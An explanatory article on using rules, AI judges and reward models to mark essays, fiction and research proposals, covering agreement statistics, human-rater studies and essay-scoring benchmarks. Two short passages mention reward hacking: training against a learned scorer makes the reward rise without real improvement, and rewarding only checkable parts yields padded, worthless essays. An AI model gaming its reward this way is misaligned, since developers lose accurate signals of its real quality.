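# Can AI judge the quality of essays, art and political analysis, and can models train on their own judgements?

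## What separates a task that rules can check from one that needs judgement?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that write text one small piece at a time. Developers first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. After this stage, called pretraining, the model is fluent but unreliable, and may follow a question with another question as readily as with an answer. In the later stages, called post-training, developers have the model attempt tasks, mark the attempts, and adjust the model to make attempts with high marks more likely. What the model becomes good at depends largely on these marks, and training requires a very large number of them.

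A task is checkable if a fixed rule or program can mark its output right or wrong, as with a sum or a piece of code with tests. A task needs judgement if its outputs can only be ranked by a person or machine assessing their quality, as with essays, pictures and political analyses. Human assessors are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use AI models as assessors and train other models on the resulting judgements.

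### Training on a rule

Reinforcement learning trains a model to increase a number called the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on a family of openly released models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the version in which a fixed function checks the answer and sets the reward. A correct answer gets a set amount, and any other answer gets zero.

Take the sum 48 + 76. The developer stores the answer, 124. The model writes sixteen attempts, each with some working and a final answer in a box, and a few lines of code compare the box with the stored answer. Suppose four attempts contain 124 and score 1, while twelve score 0. The average is 0.25. Training now makes the four successful attempts more probable and the twelve failures less so, according to this formula:

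advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Here each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so a rare success changes the model more than a common failure does. If all sixteen attempts succeed, or all sixteen fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. The developer repeats this process with many thousands of problems, without ever showing the model how to add.

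To check a model's program for sorting a list of numbers, the developer runs it on test cases, such as an empty list, a list with repeats and a list with negative numbers, and rewards any code that passes them all. Comparing the code with a stored solution would fail most good answers, because thousands of different programs will sort a list correctly.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method on a large scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how its researchers checked boxed answers in mathematics and tested code with a compiler and test cases. They sampled sixteen attempts per question and added a reward for keeping to a set format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor, without any human-written solutions to imitate. The researchers deliberately kept learned scoring models out of this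 stage because, in their experience, long training against such a model leads to reward hacking, in which the reward rises without any improvement in what the developers wanted it to measure. A rule that compares the model's numerical answer with the correct one leaves much less to exploit.

### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei generalizes this kind of result in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His verifier's law is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The law is based on the difference between how hard a task is to do and how hard it is to check. A sudoku takes a long time to fill in but almost no time to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Wei includes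 essay writing among these, because checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

"Proportional" has no units here, so the law is best read as a rule of thumb. Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. This evidence is weaker than it looks. Wei also notes that a benchmark that is hard to verify would struggle to become popular, so tasks on which poor checking held AI back would be missing from the record. The mechanism is more persuasive, because many quick and accurate scores allow many useful adjustments to the model.

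Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on. We can apply them to a 600-word essay on why a governing party lost its majority.

- Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is. Two well-informed readers can disagree about the essay without either having made a mistake.
- Fast to verify: a check takes seconds. A person needs a few minutes to read 600 words and far longer to look up the claims in them.
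- Scalable to verify: many checks can run at once. With human readers, each extra essay costs another reading.
- Low noise: the verdict follows quality closely. A reader may mark the same essay differently on another day, or give credit for length and polish.
- Continuous reward: many solutions to one problem can be put in order of merit. On this property the essay does better than the sum, because essays come in every grade from dreadful to excellent and a sum is right or wrong.

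The case for using an AI model to mark essays depends on its ability to mark many of them quickly. It does nothing to make human readers agree with each other, and its marks may be at least as noisy as theirs.

### How much of an essay a program can check

Wei points out that preparation can make a task more checkable. For example, a competition problem is easy to mark with an answer key. Parts of the election essay also become checkable if the developer first collects the official results and transcripts of the main speeches. A program can then count the words, search the transcripts for each quotation, compare each figure with the published one, and confirm that the essay has the three sections the brief asked for. Tulu 3 included instructions with verifiable outcomes among its checkable tasks, alongside mathematics.

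Insight, fairness and style need judgement. Even a single sentence can need both kinds of checking. A program can confirm that a quotation matches the transcript word for word, but the quotation may still mislead if the speaker took it back a moment later. A program can also check the claim that "turnout fell by four points", but whether "the government lost its majority because turnout fell" depends on how the people who stayed at home would have voted, which no table of results contains. An essay can even pass every check and be worthless, for example if it is a string of accurate figures padded to 600 words. A developer who rewarded only the checkable parts would be training a model to write essays like this.

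Much of what people ask a language model to do needs judgement. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) observes that many instruction-following tasks have no single exact check, and proposes a learned verifier instead. No checking program exists for open-ended writing, and *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) says that training without one usually produces fluent but low-quality text, now commonly known as "AI slop".

Like essays, code cannot be fully checked by rules. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR studied a benchmark that uses automated tests to mark repairs to real open-source software. Four maintainers from three of the software projects reviewed 296 AI-written repairs without knowing whether a person or a machine had written each one. They also accepted only 68% of a set of human repairs that the projects had in fact adopted. After METR corrected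 for this inconsistency, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI repairs that passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem. The AI systems dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise after criticism, so the share may well be different for current ones. Tests can also reject valid repairs. OpenAI found that some benchmark tests are too strict because they were written to confirm one particular change rather than to accept any valid solution.

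Rules can check some tasks more fully than others. For a sum, a test measures almost perfectly what people want from the work. It does this fairly well for a short program and poorly for an essay.

### AI judges and reward models

Where no rule will do, developers use two kinds of automatic assessor.

An AI judge is a language model that a developer asks either to score one output on a scale (absolute scoring) or to choose the better of two (pairwise comparison). The share of pairwise comparisons that a model wins is its win rate. The judge receives the task, the output or outputs, and instructions, which often include a written list of criteria called a rubric. Researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). In that study, six models answered 80 questions, and AI judges and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about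 3,000 votes on the answers. The study defined agreement between two types of judge as the probability that a randomly chosen judge of each type would give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. This measures how well an AI judge matches people, which is the firmest test available when there is no answer key.

A reward model is a model that developers train on recorded preferences to give any output a numerical score, usually with no explanation. The preferences may come from people or from an AI judge. DeepSeek used an AI judge for the general-purpose part of R1's training. Its researchers had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of answers four times, and they shuffled the order of the answers to cancel any bias towards the one it read first. They averaged the four verdicts, dropped pairs with no clear winner, and kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length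 so that the reward model would not simply learn to favour long ones. This left about 66,000 pairs.

Pairwise choices become scores through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If outputs a and b have scores r_a and r_b, then

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. The higher-scoring output has a 73% chance if it leads by 1, 88% if it leads by 2, and 95% if it leads by 3. The reward model starts training with arbitrary scores. For each recorded choice, the developer computes the probability that the formula assigns to the actual winner and takes its negative logarithm as a penalty. The penalty is 0.31 if the winner's score was 1 higher than the loser's and 1.31 if it was 1 lower, and the larger penalty produces a larger correction to the scores. After many thousands of pairs,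 the scores match most of the recorded choices, and the model can also score outputs that nobody has compared.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 4 does not by itself mean "good". The formula also puts all outputs on a single scale. If essay a beats b 73% of the time and b beats c 73% of the time, the formula predicts that a beats c 88% of the time, whatever actual readers would do. A 50% result can mean either that readers find two essays equally good or that half of them strongly prefer the plain one and half the ornate one. The reward model gives the two essays equal scores in both cases.

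### Three routes from a verdict to training data

Suppose a model writes four drafts of the election essay and a reward model scores them 2.1, 1.4, 0.3 and −0.6. A developer can use these scores in three ways.

The simplest method is to keep the best draft. The developer discards three drafts and trains the model to reproduce the one that scored 2.1. Choosing the top draft of N is called best-of-N, and filtering drafts this way for training is called rejection sampling. DeepSeek used rejection sampling midway through R1's training, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). An intermediate model produced candidates, and the selected ones went into a training set of about 800,000 samples. The model doesn't train on the discarded drafts, so it never learns what was wrong with them.

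Developers can use the bad drafts in preference pairs. They pair the draft that scored 2.1 with the one that scored −0.6, and train the model to make the first more probable relative to the second. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), requires only a choice between the two drafts, so the AI judge doesn't have to give scores.

The remaining route feeds the scores straight into reinforcement learning. The four drafts average 0.8, and the formula above turns their scores into advantages of about +1.26, +0.58, −0.48 and −1.36. Every draft pushes the model by an amount that depends on how its score compares with the average, and new drafts replace the old ones as the model changes. This takes many scores. One fairly small experiment, described below, used 60 rounds of 1,024 answers, which is more than 61,000 scores. Reward models suit this work because they are quick. Bhaskar,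 Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, compared algorithms of both kinds on the same small models. The group formula gave the best results, but direct preference optimisation was also effective.

### Does progress on checkable tasks carry over to writing?

If training a model on mathematics also made it better at writing essays, developers would not need to solve the problem of judging essays. They could train on mathematics alone, where answers are easy to mark reliably.

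Skills carry over from one checkable task to another, but less well to writing. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) took a model that had been through pretraining and an initial round of instruction, then trained it only on logic puzzles. Its ceiling on a set of hard mathematics problems rose from 16% to 36%. But R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek trained on rules alone, was limited at writing and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. DeepSeek added more training stages to fix these problems.

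Bhaskar and colleagues compared four models with mathematical training against four of their own, which they had trained on everyday requests with a reward model. Averaged over three chat benchmarks and one of creative writing, the mathematical models scored between 8 and 37, and the others between 42 and 54. But on creative writing alone, three of the four mathematical models beat the ordinary chat version of the model family they came from, so mathematical training had not obviously spoiled their prose. Several of the four had also learned by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions, which may have lowered their scores. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that models that learned mathematics by reinforcement carried their gains into other tasks much better than models that learned it by imitation, which often lost skills they had before.

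Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Where and What to Reward?*. They started each run from the same small model, used the same algorithm and number of prompts (5,000), and varied only the choice of prompts and the source of the reward. They tested every version on mathematics and on chat. An AI judge compared the chat answers with those of a reference model, with a correction for length.

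| Training in the experiment by Yin and colleagues | Mathematics (% correct) | Chat (% win rate) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, marked by rule | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, scored by reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Questions from many subjects, marked against reference answers | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Questions from many subjects, scored by reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
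| Chat requests, scored by reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Mathematics training raised the win rate in chat from 4.3% to 29.9%, about half of what chat training achieved. More checkable data did not close the gap, since a model from another project with 46 times as many prompts reached only 30.3%. Chat training transferred to mathematics almost completely. The chat model, trained without an answer key, scored within a point of the mathematics specialist, although it stayed behind on the hardest competition problems. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may already encode something about correct reasoning.

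The chat column is open to some doubt because a reward model guided the training and an AI judge scored the answers. If both favour the same qualities, the chat-trained model would win partly because its answers have those qualities. Yin and colleagues repeated the scoring with a second AI judge and got the same order at lower scores (21.9% against 8.9%). On another chat benchmark, the gap remained after a correction for length and formatting. However, no human readers took part, and the requests were everyday chat, which is much easier than an essay that has to sustain an argument.

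Developers can combine different kinds of reward. When Yin and colleagues mixed mathematics and chat prompts under one reward model, the model kept its gains in mathematics and its chat win rate reached 54%. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which checkable rewards and rubric scores did better together than either did alone. The order of training also seems to matter, since the chat win rate fell from 61.2% to 52.2% when mathematics training followed chat training.

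Something similar may have happened in a commercial product. In January 2026, a questioner at a developer event told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that users found GPT-5.2's prose "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of the older GPT-4.5. "I think we just screwed that up," Altman replied, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He explained that the company had limited bandwidth and had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. By his account, writing was neglected, which gives no reason to think that training on code damages prose. But it does count against the hope that better reasoning automatically improves writing.

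By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan saw a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*). Their main example is that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had produced. The same may not hold for essays, and the gap can widen even while AI improves at both kinds of task. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues, training a model on mathematics alone improved its chat answers sevenfold, but they were still far worse than those of a model whose reward came from judging chat.

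## Do people agree enough about quality for a machine to have a target?

The chat scores in that experiment came from an AI judge, so they are reliable only if the judge is. Essays have no answer key, so researchers test the judge by counting how often its verdicts match people's. If two careful readers often prefer different essays, no judge can always match both, and a low match rate may be due more to the readers' disagreement than to the judge's mistakes.

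Suppose that two readers picked at random prefer the same essay in a pair 80% of the time. The best possible AI judge would always choose the essay that most readers prefer. How often it matches a single reader depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If readers are unanimous on 60% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, the judge matches a reader 80% of the time (all of the 60% and half of the 40%). If every pair splits readers 89 to 11, it matches a reader 89% of the time, the highest rate possible when readers agree with each other 80% of the time. When readers agree only 53% of the time, the best judge matches a reader between 53% and 62% of the time.

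An AI judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, without having better taste than they do. A judge that stays close to the majority view will do this, because individual readers sometimes differ from that view. In the MT-Bench study, with ties left out, OpenAI's GPT-4 matched human verdicts 85% of the time, while people matched each other 81% of the time.

### Correcting for luck

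Two readers who tossed coins instead of reading would still agree on about half of all essays. The psychologist Jacob Cohen published a correction for this in 1960, called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Take two readers who sort 100 essays into good and poor. Each calls half of them good, and they agree on 80.

| | Reader B: good | Reader B: poor |
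|---|---|---|
| Reader A: good | 40 | 10 |
| Reader A: poor | 10 | 40 |

If their verdicts were independent, both would say "good" for 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the essays and "poor" for another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means that the readers achieved 60% of the possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 0 means that they agreed no more often than chance, and a negative kappa means that they agreed less often.

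The correction matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose each reader calls 90 of the 100 essays good, and they again agree on 80. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11. Each reader called ten essays poor, but the two lists have no essay in common. The agreement rate is still 80%, but these verdicts would not help a developer who wanted to throw out the poor essays.

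Kappa has no natural pass mark. Richard Landis and Gary Koch's widely used 1977 scale labels values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but they admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. Kappa also doesn't show why readers disagree, and the reason matters a good deal for training a model.

### Why readers disagree

Two readers may prefer different essays on the lost election because one of them skimmed the paragraph that answers the obvious objection. A second reading or a short conversation will usually correct this mistake.

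Two markers might both read every line of an essay and still disagree because one marks mainly for accuracy and the other for originality. They could resolve this by agreeing on how much each quality should count. A rubric sets those weights in advance, but someone still has to choose them.

Two readers may also agree on the facts and on how much each quality should count, yet one finds the clipped, dry prose bracing and the other finds it cold. This is a difference of taste. Either can point to sentences, hoping the other will come to hear them differently, but neither has made an error the other could correct.

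A developer can reduce the effect of careless reading by collecting more verdicts, since errors in different directions tend to cancel out. Averaging works less well when readers differ in their standards or tastes. If half the readers want plain prose and half want ornate prose, the highest average score may go to an essay that mixes the two and that nobody would have chosen.

### Ten researchers and 92 pairs

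Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tried to build a reliable target for judging research proposals in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Experts disagree a great deal about the quality of such proposals. The team took 93 proposals by full-time researchers and had Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 infer questions that might have prompted each one. They discarded weak questions, added some of their own, and ended up with 45. The model then wrote 135 new proposals to answer them.

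Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Four of them were assigned to each question. They first read its three proposals alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair and revised their scores. They spent only about 18 minutes reading and 12 minutes discussing per question. Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preferences matched those of the two people in the other pair.

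| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion (%) | Agreement after discussion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56 | 46 |
| Medium | 49 | 42 |
| Strong | 59 | 68 |
| Any | 53 | 49 |

Before discussion, then, experienced researchers agreed about as often as they would have by chance. Discussion alone did not produce the headline rise from 53% to 68%, since agreement across all verdicts was slightly lower after discussion than before. Agreement was clearly above chance only when a researcher had discussed the proposals and still felt strongly confident, which was the case in 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion. Among confident verdicts, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but with numbers this small, even that increase could be due to chance.

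Baig and colleagues also recorded the conversations and used an AI model to sort the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 6% both found the text confusing. Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, caused 23%, and ignorance of earlier work caused 9%. In 21% the researchers gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty, or combined them differently. Another 5% were about whether a proposal answered its question, and 19% had other causes.

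Careless or confused reading therefore explains less than a quarter of the disagreement. About a third concerns facts, and an experiment could settle many of those disputes. Differing standards account for at least a fifth. Taste in the narrow sense has no category of its own, perhaps because the documents have a practical purpose, so any disagreement over taste falls within the remaining 19%.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The team estimates that other researchers agree with the recorded preference in these pairs 77% of the time.

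Most of the pairs behind that estimate join proposals written for different questions, and often no single outsider had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore picked one outsider's score at random for each proposal and treated the proposal with the higher score as the preferred one. Some people mark more generously than others, so this method probably understates agreement a little. On the 50 pairs where one outsider had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

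The models did much worse. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and the weakest model scored about 41%. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about plus or minus ten points, so Fable 5 was only just above chance and the results are too imprecise to rank the others. Fable 5 did better with more reasoning, having scored 48% on its lowest effort setting.

Some of the models' errors came from dwelling on how well each proposal answered its question when both proposals in a pair had the same question. The rubric had asked the judges, human and AI, not to do this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs with different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. Swapping the order of the two proposals could also move a model's stated probability by up to 25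 points.

Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, even the lowest score, 41%, may be bad luck. A score that stayed well under 50% on a larger set would mean that the model could tell the proposals apart but consistently picked the ones the researchers rejected.

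These models do have some research judgement. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured something close to it without asking anyone's opinion. In eight open-ended research tasks, a model chose the experiments and interpreted the results while a separate, fixed coding agent did the programming. Sherburn scored the model by how much computing it needed to match the best human expert who tried the task. The top model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much as that expert. This result is compatible with the TASTE result, because *TasteVal* tests how to investigate a given problem, while many of the TASTE pairs also test which problem deserves the effort. Baig and colleagues also had no direct measure of success like Sherburn's and could only measure agreement with ten people.

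The comparison of 60% with 77% also slightly favours the people, because both the recorded preferences and the scores behind the 77% came from researchers who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while the models had no such discussion.

### What a filter for agreement leaves out

Baig and colleagues had good reason to filter the verdicts. Researchers agreed on the unfiltered ones at most 53% of the time, so even a perfect judge could not have scored much above 60%, and they would have learned almost nothing from the test. DeepSeek similarly dropped pairs with no clear winner from the training data for its reward model.

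The drawback is that the remaining 92 pairs are the easy ones. They exclude close calls and everything the researchers felt unsure about, which made up most of their verdicts. A judge that does well on these pairs can recognise a large difference in quality, but it may not be able to choose between two decent proposals. For many of those choices, the researchers' own verdicts give no answer to test it against.

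This is awkward for training, because best-of-N requires the judge to make that kind of choice. The candidates are one model's drafts in answer to one request, so they tend to be similar. Only 18 of the 92 pairs contained two answers to the same question, and Fable 5 did worst on those.

Filtering for agreement also removes work that divides people, such as an essay that half of readers think is brilliant and half think is unbearable. A reward model trained on what remains will learn what nearly everyone likes, but nothing about essays like this one. A developer could instead keep pairs on which readers disagree and record the even split, but would then need another way to decide whether the model should write more such essays.

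Finally, people can agree because they overlook the same things. Baig and colleagues warn that the ten researchers, who came from two organisations, may not hold views typical of the field. Agreement among people with the same training is some evidence of quality, but they would also agree if that training had taught them poor standards.

### Trained writers and general readers

How much people agree about the quality of fiction depends on who is reading. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 writers, nearly all of whom had taken or were taking a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the American graduate degree in creative writing. The writers and three AI models wrote passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. The 28 writers and 131 lay readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and explained their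 choices.

When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, the trained writers preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time. After Chakrabarty and Dhillon fine-tuned a model, training it further on an author's complete works, the trained writers preferred the AI passage 62% of the time. The lay readers preferred AI writing both with and without fine-tuning.

A closely related paper, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), reports verdicts from 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated members of the public on quality and, separately, on likeness to the author's style. With ordinary prompting, the public preferred the AI writing for quality but had no significant preference on style. After fine-tuning, they preferred the AI passages on both counts, by a wider margin than the trained readers did. The models were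 GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, so these results are more useful as evidence about readers than as a guide to how well current models write.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also calculated kappa within each group:

| Question and type of AI passage | κ, trained readers | κ, general readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Quality, fine-tuned | 0.67 | 0.12 |
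| Style, prompted | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Style, fine-tuned | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The second row is the most instructive. By this paper's estimate, trained readers had a 58% chance of preferring the fine-tuned AI passage for quality, so as a group they were fairly evenly divided between people and machines. But they agreed well about which passage in each pair was better, and it was sometimes the human one and sometimes the AI one. General readers favored AI more clearly, with a 70% chance of preferring its passage, but they hardly agreed about individual pairs.

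Both groups therefore supply a target, but an AI judge could learn from the trained readers which of two passages is better, and from the general readers little more than what sort of passage people tend to like. A judge could match the general readers about 70% of the time by always choosing the fine-tuned AI passage, and it would have matched the trained writers in 82.7% of the earlier comparisons by always choosing the human one. Any report of how often an AI judge agrees with people needs to rule out these shortcuts. Kappa does so, because a judge that always gives the same verdict gets a kappa of 0.

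Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low agreement among general readers to varied tastes, but it could also come from people on a paid survey site reading in a hurry. Kappa cannot separate the two explanations, but showing each reader some of the same pairs again a week later would help. People with unusual but settled tastes would repeat their choices, while people who had barely read the passages would often contradict themselves.

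The two groups also gave different reasons for their choices. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay readers mostly praised flow, organisation and clarity, and often called a passage "easier to follow". Trained writers discussed the narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and how these served the meaning of the piece. The groups seem to have disagreed because they had different standards, rather than because either read carelessly.

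The trained writers were less likely to prefer a prompted passage the more confidently a detection program classed it as AI-written. General readers showed this tendency much less. By one estimate, clichés accounted for about 16% of the effect. After the models were fine-tuned, the program flagged only 3% of the AI passages, compared with 97% before, and the effect largely disappeared.

### Whose judgement?

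Developers who want an AI judge of fiction must therefore choose between the public's judgements and those of trained writers. The public is the larger audience. The trained writers notice more and agree more with each other, but they are a narrow group, aged 25 to 35, living in the United States and taught in similar programmes. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl's account of how the leading slogan of those programmes changed from "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "Find your voice" in the two decades after, so an AI judge trained on the experts of 1950 would have learned a different standard.

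David Hume faced the same choice in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) and sided with the experts. He thought beauty is a feeling in the reader, not a property of the poem, but that some readers are better placed to have that feeling. The standard of taste, in his view, is the joint verdict of critics who have good sense, delicate perception, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. He illustrated delicate perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine and praise it, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The others laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap.

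Hume's account fits the MFA readers fairly well. They had practice and wide comparison, and the blind test protected them from one obvious prejudice. But nothing in a novel can prove a critic right, as the key at the bottom of the barrel did in Hume's story. We have to identify good critics by their general qualities or by whether later generations come to share their verdicts, which a developer cannot wait to find out. Hume's own judgement shows the risk of relying on the critics of one's time. He thought it as absurd to rank John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison as to call a molehill as high as a mountain, yet many readers today would put Bunyan first.

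Hume also accepted that even good critics would sometimes disagree. A person may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume saw no mistake in any of these preferences. This suggests that an AI judge would have more than one target, or a target that depends on the reader.

Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) casts doubt on counting people's verdicts. Someone who calls a wine pleasant means that it is pleasant to them, and accepts that others may differ. Someone who calls a poem beautiful demands that everyone else find it beautiful too, but cannot prove that they should, because the judgement rests on a feeling of pleasure and not on a rule. The demand is about how people ought to respond, so a survey of how they do respond can neither establish nor refute it. Kant describes a young poet who keeps believing in his poem even though the public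 and his friends dislike it, and who changes his mind only later, when practice has sharpened his own judgement.

On this view, an AI judge that matches 90% of readers predicts their opinions well, but it has not shown that the poem deserves their admiration. Accurate prediction may be all a developer wants, especially if the aim is to please customers. It is not enough for a developer who wants the model to write better than its readers currently expect.

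When writers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study learned that they had preferred AI passages, many said in interviews that they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Some began to see the value of writing in the process and intention behind it instead of in the finished text. Hume might have called this prejudice, since the words had not changed. But if these writers are right, a judge that sees only the text cannot assess everything that matters.

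Frank Sibley argues in "Aesthetic Concepts" (1959) that no list of ordinary features, such as pale colours or a curving line, can guarantee that a term like "graceful", "delicate" or "garish" applies. If Sibley is right, a developer can't avoid the choice of readers by writing down a standard for these terms. We can always point to ordinary features to support using such a term, but the same features can have different effects in different works. Regular metre and rhyme can make one poem powerful and another monotonous. A person without taste could know every ordinary feature of a vase and still be unable to work out from them that it was delicate.

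Sibley did allow that a work's features can rule out an aesthetic term. We can know without seeing it that a painting made only of a few bars of very pale blue and grey is not garish. A rubric can use the same kind of rule to reject an essay with no argument or a story full of clichés. It can also reward an essay's accuracy, since Sibley's argument covers only qualities that take taste to perceive. But a rubric that gave points for vivid images and varied sentences would also give them to bad writing with plenty of both. A reward model doesn't need a list of good features because it learns from examples of what people preferred, which again raises the question of which people to ask.

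## How well do machines grade essays and stories?

Trained markers are usually the people to ask about the quality of a school essay, and machines have imitated them since the 1960s. The first system, Project Essay Grade (1966), predicted the mark a person would give from surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Later systems counted more features, and current ones often use language models. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 studies of language models as markers and found that agreement with human raters (kappa) ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. They concluded that agreement depends heavily on context. Agreement also varies greatly depending on whether a developer has fitted the model to human marks or only given it a rubric and an essay.

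### Fitting a scorer to human marks

Developers build a fitted scorer from essays that people have already marked. They usually use the collection from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a 2012 competition sponsored by the Hewlett Foundation. It holds 12,978 English essays by American students in grades 7 to 10, each answering one of eight questions. Two people marked each essay, and a rule combined their marks into one official score. For some questions, the rule was to add the two marks.

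Ormerod, Malhotra and Jafari (2021), in *Automated essay scoring using efficient transformer-based language models*, trained small language models to predict the official scores. They converted every score to a number between 0 and 1. On a six-point scale, a 4 becomes 0.583, the middle of the fourth of six equal bands. If the model predicts 0.70 for that essay, the prediction falls in the fifth band, so the essay gets a 5. Training adjusts the model to reduce the squared error, which is about 0.014 in this example. They split the collection into five parts and held back each part in turn for testing, so that no model was tested on essays it had learned from.

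### Quadratic weighted kappa

The kappa of the previous section treats a 3 against a 4 as just as bad as a 1 against a 6. Essay researchers therefore use quadratic weighted kappa, in which the penalty grows with the square of the gap:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between two markers' scores for the same essay) / (average squared gap when the scores are paired at random)

As before, a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose a teacher gives four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a machine gives them 3, 3, 4 and 4. The squared gaps between their marks are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.5. Pairing the two sets of marks at random would give an average of 1.5, so kappa is 1 − 0.5/1.5, or 0.67. A second machine gives each essay one mark more than the teacher did (3, 4, 5 and 6) and gets a kappa of 0.71.

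Both machines have a kappa close to 0.70, the usual minimum for using an automatic scorer. The teacher can correct the second machine's marks by subtracting one, but can't recover the difference between the two best essays from the first machine's marks. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) makes this point about kappa in general. Squeezing marks towards the middle is a common fault of language models.

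### Scores on the ASAP essays

On the ASAP essays, two human markers agree with an average kappa of 0.754. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, shows why a machine can score higher than this. He treats each mark as a true score plus an error, where the true score is the average that the whole pool of possible markers would give. A kappa of 0.754 implies that about three quarters of the variation in one person's marks comes from differences in true score, and the rest from error. Averaging two people's marks halves the variation due to error to 0.123, so differences in true score account for 0.754 / (0.754 + 0.123), or 86%, of the variation in the averaged marks.

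A machine that predicted true scores perfectly would reach an agreement of about 0.93 (√0.86) with the averaged marks. A machine as error-prone as one person would reach 0.805 (√(0.754 × 0.86)). This is higher than the human figure of 0.754 only because the machine's marks are compared with the average of two people's marks rather than with one person's.

| Marker or system | κ on ASAP |
|---|---|
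| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with instructions only | 0.430 |
| EASE, fitted to hand-chosen features | 0.699 |
| One human marker against another | 0.754 |
| BERT (a small language model) with hand-chosen features | 0.801 |
| RLAES | 0.803 |
| A machine as accurate as one marker (Uto's estimate) | 0.805 |
| NPCR, a 2022 system that compares essays in pairs | 0.817 |
| Perfect prediction of true scores (Uto's estimate) | 0.926 |

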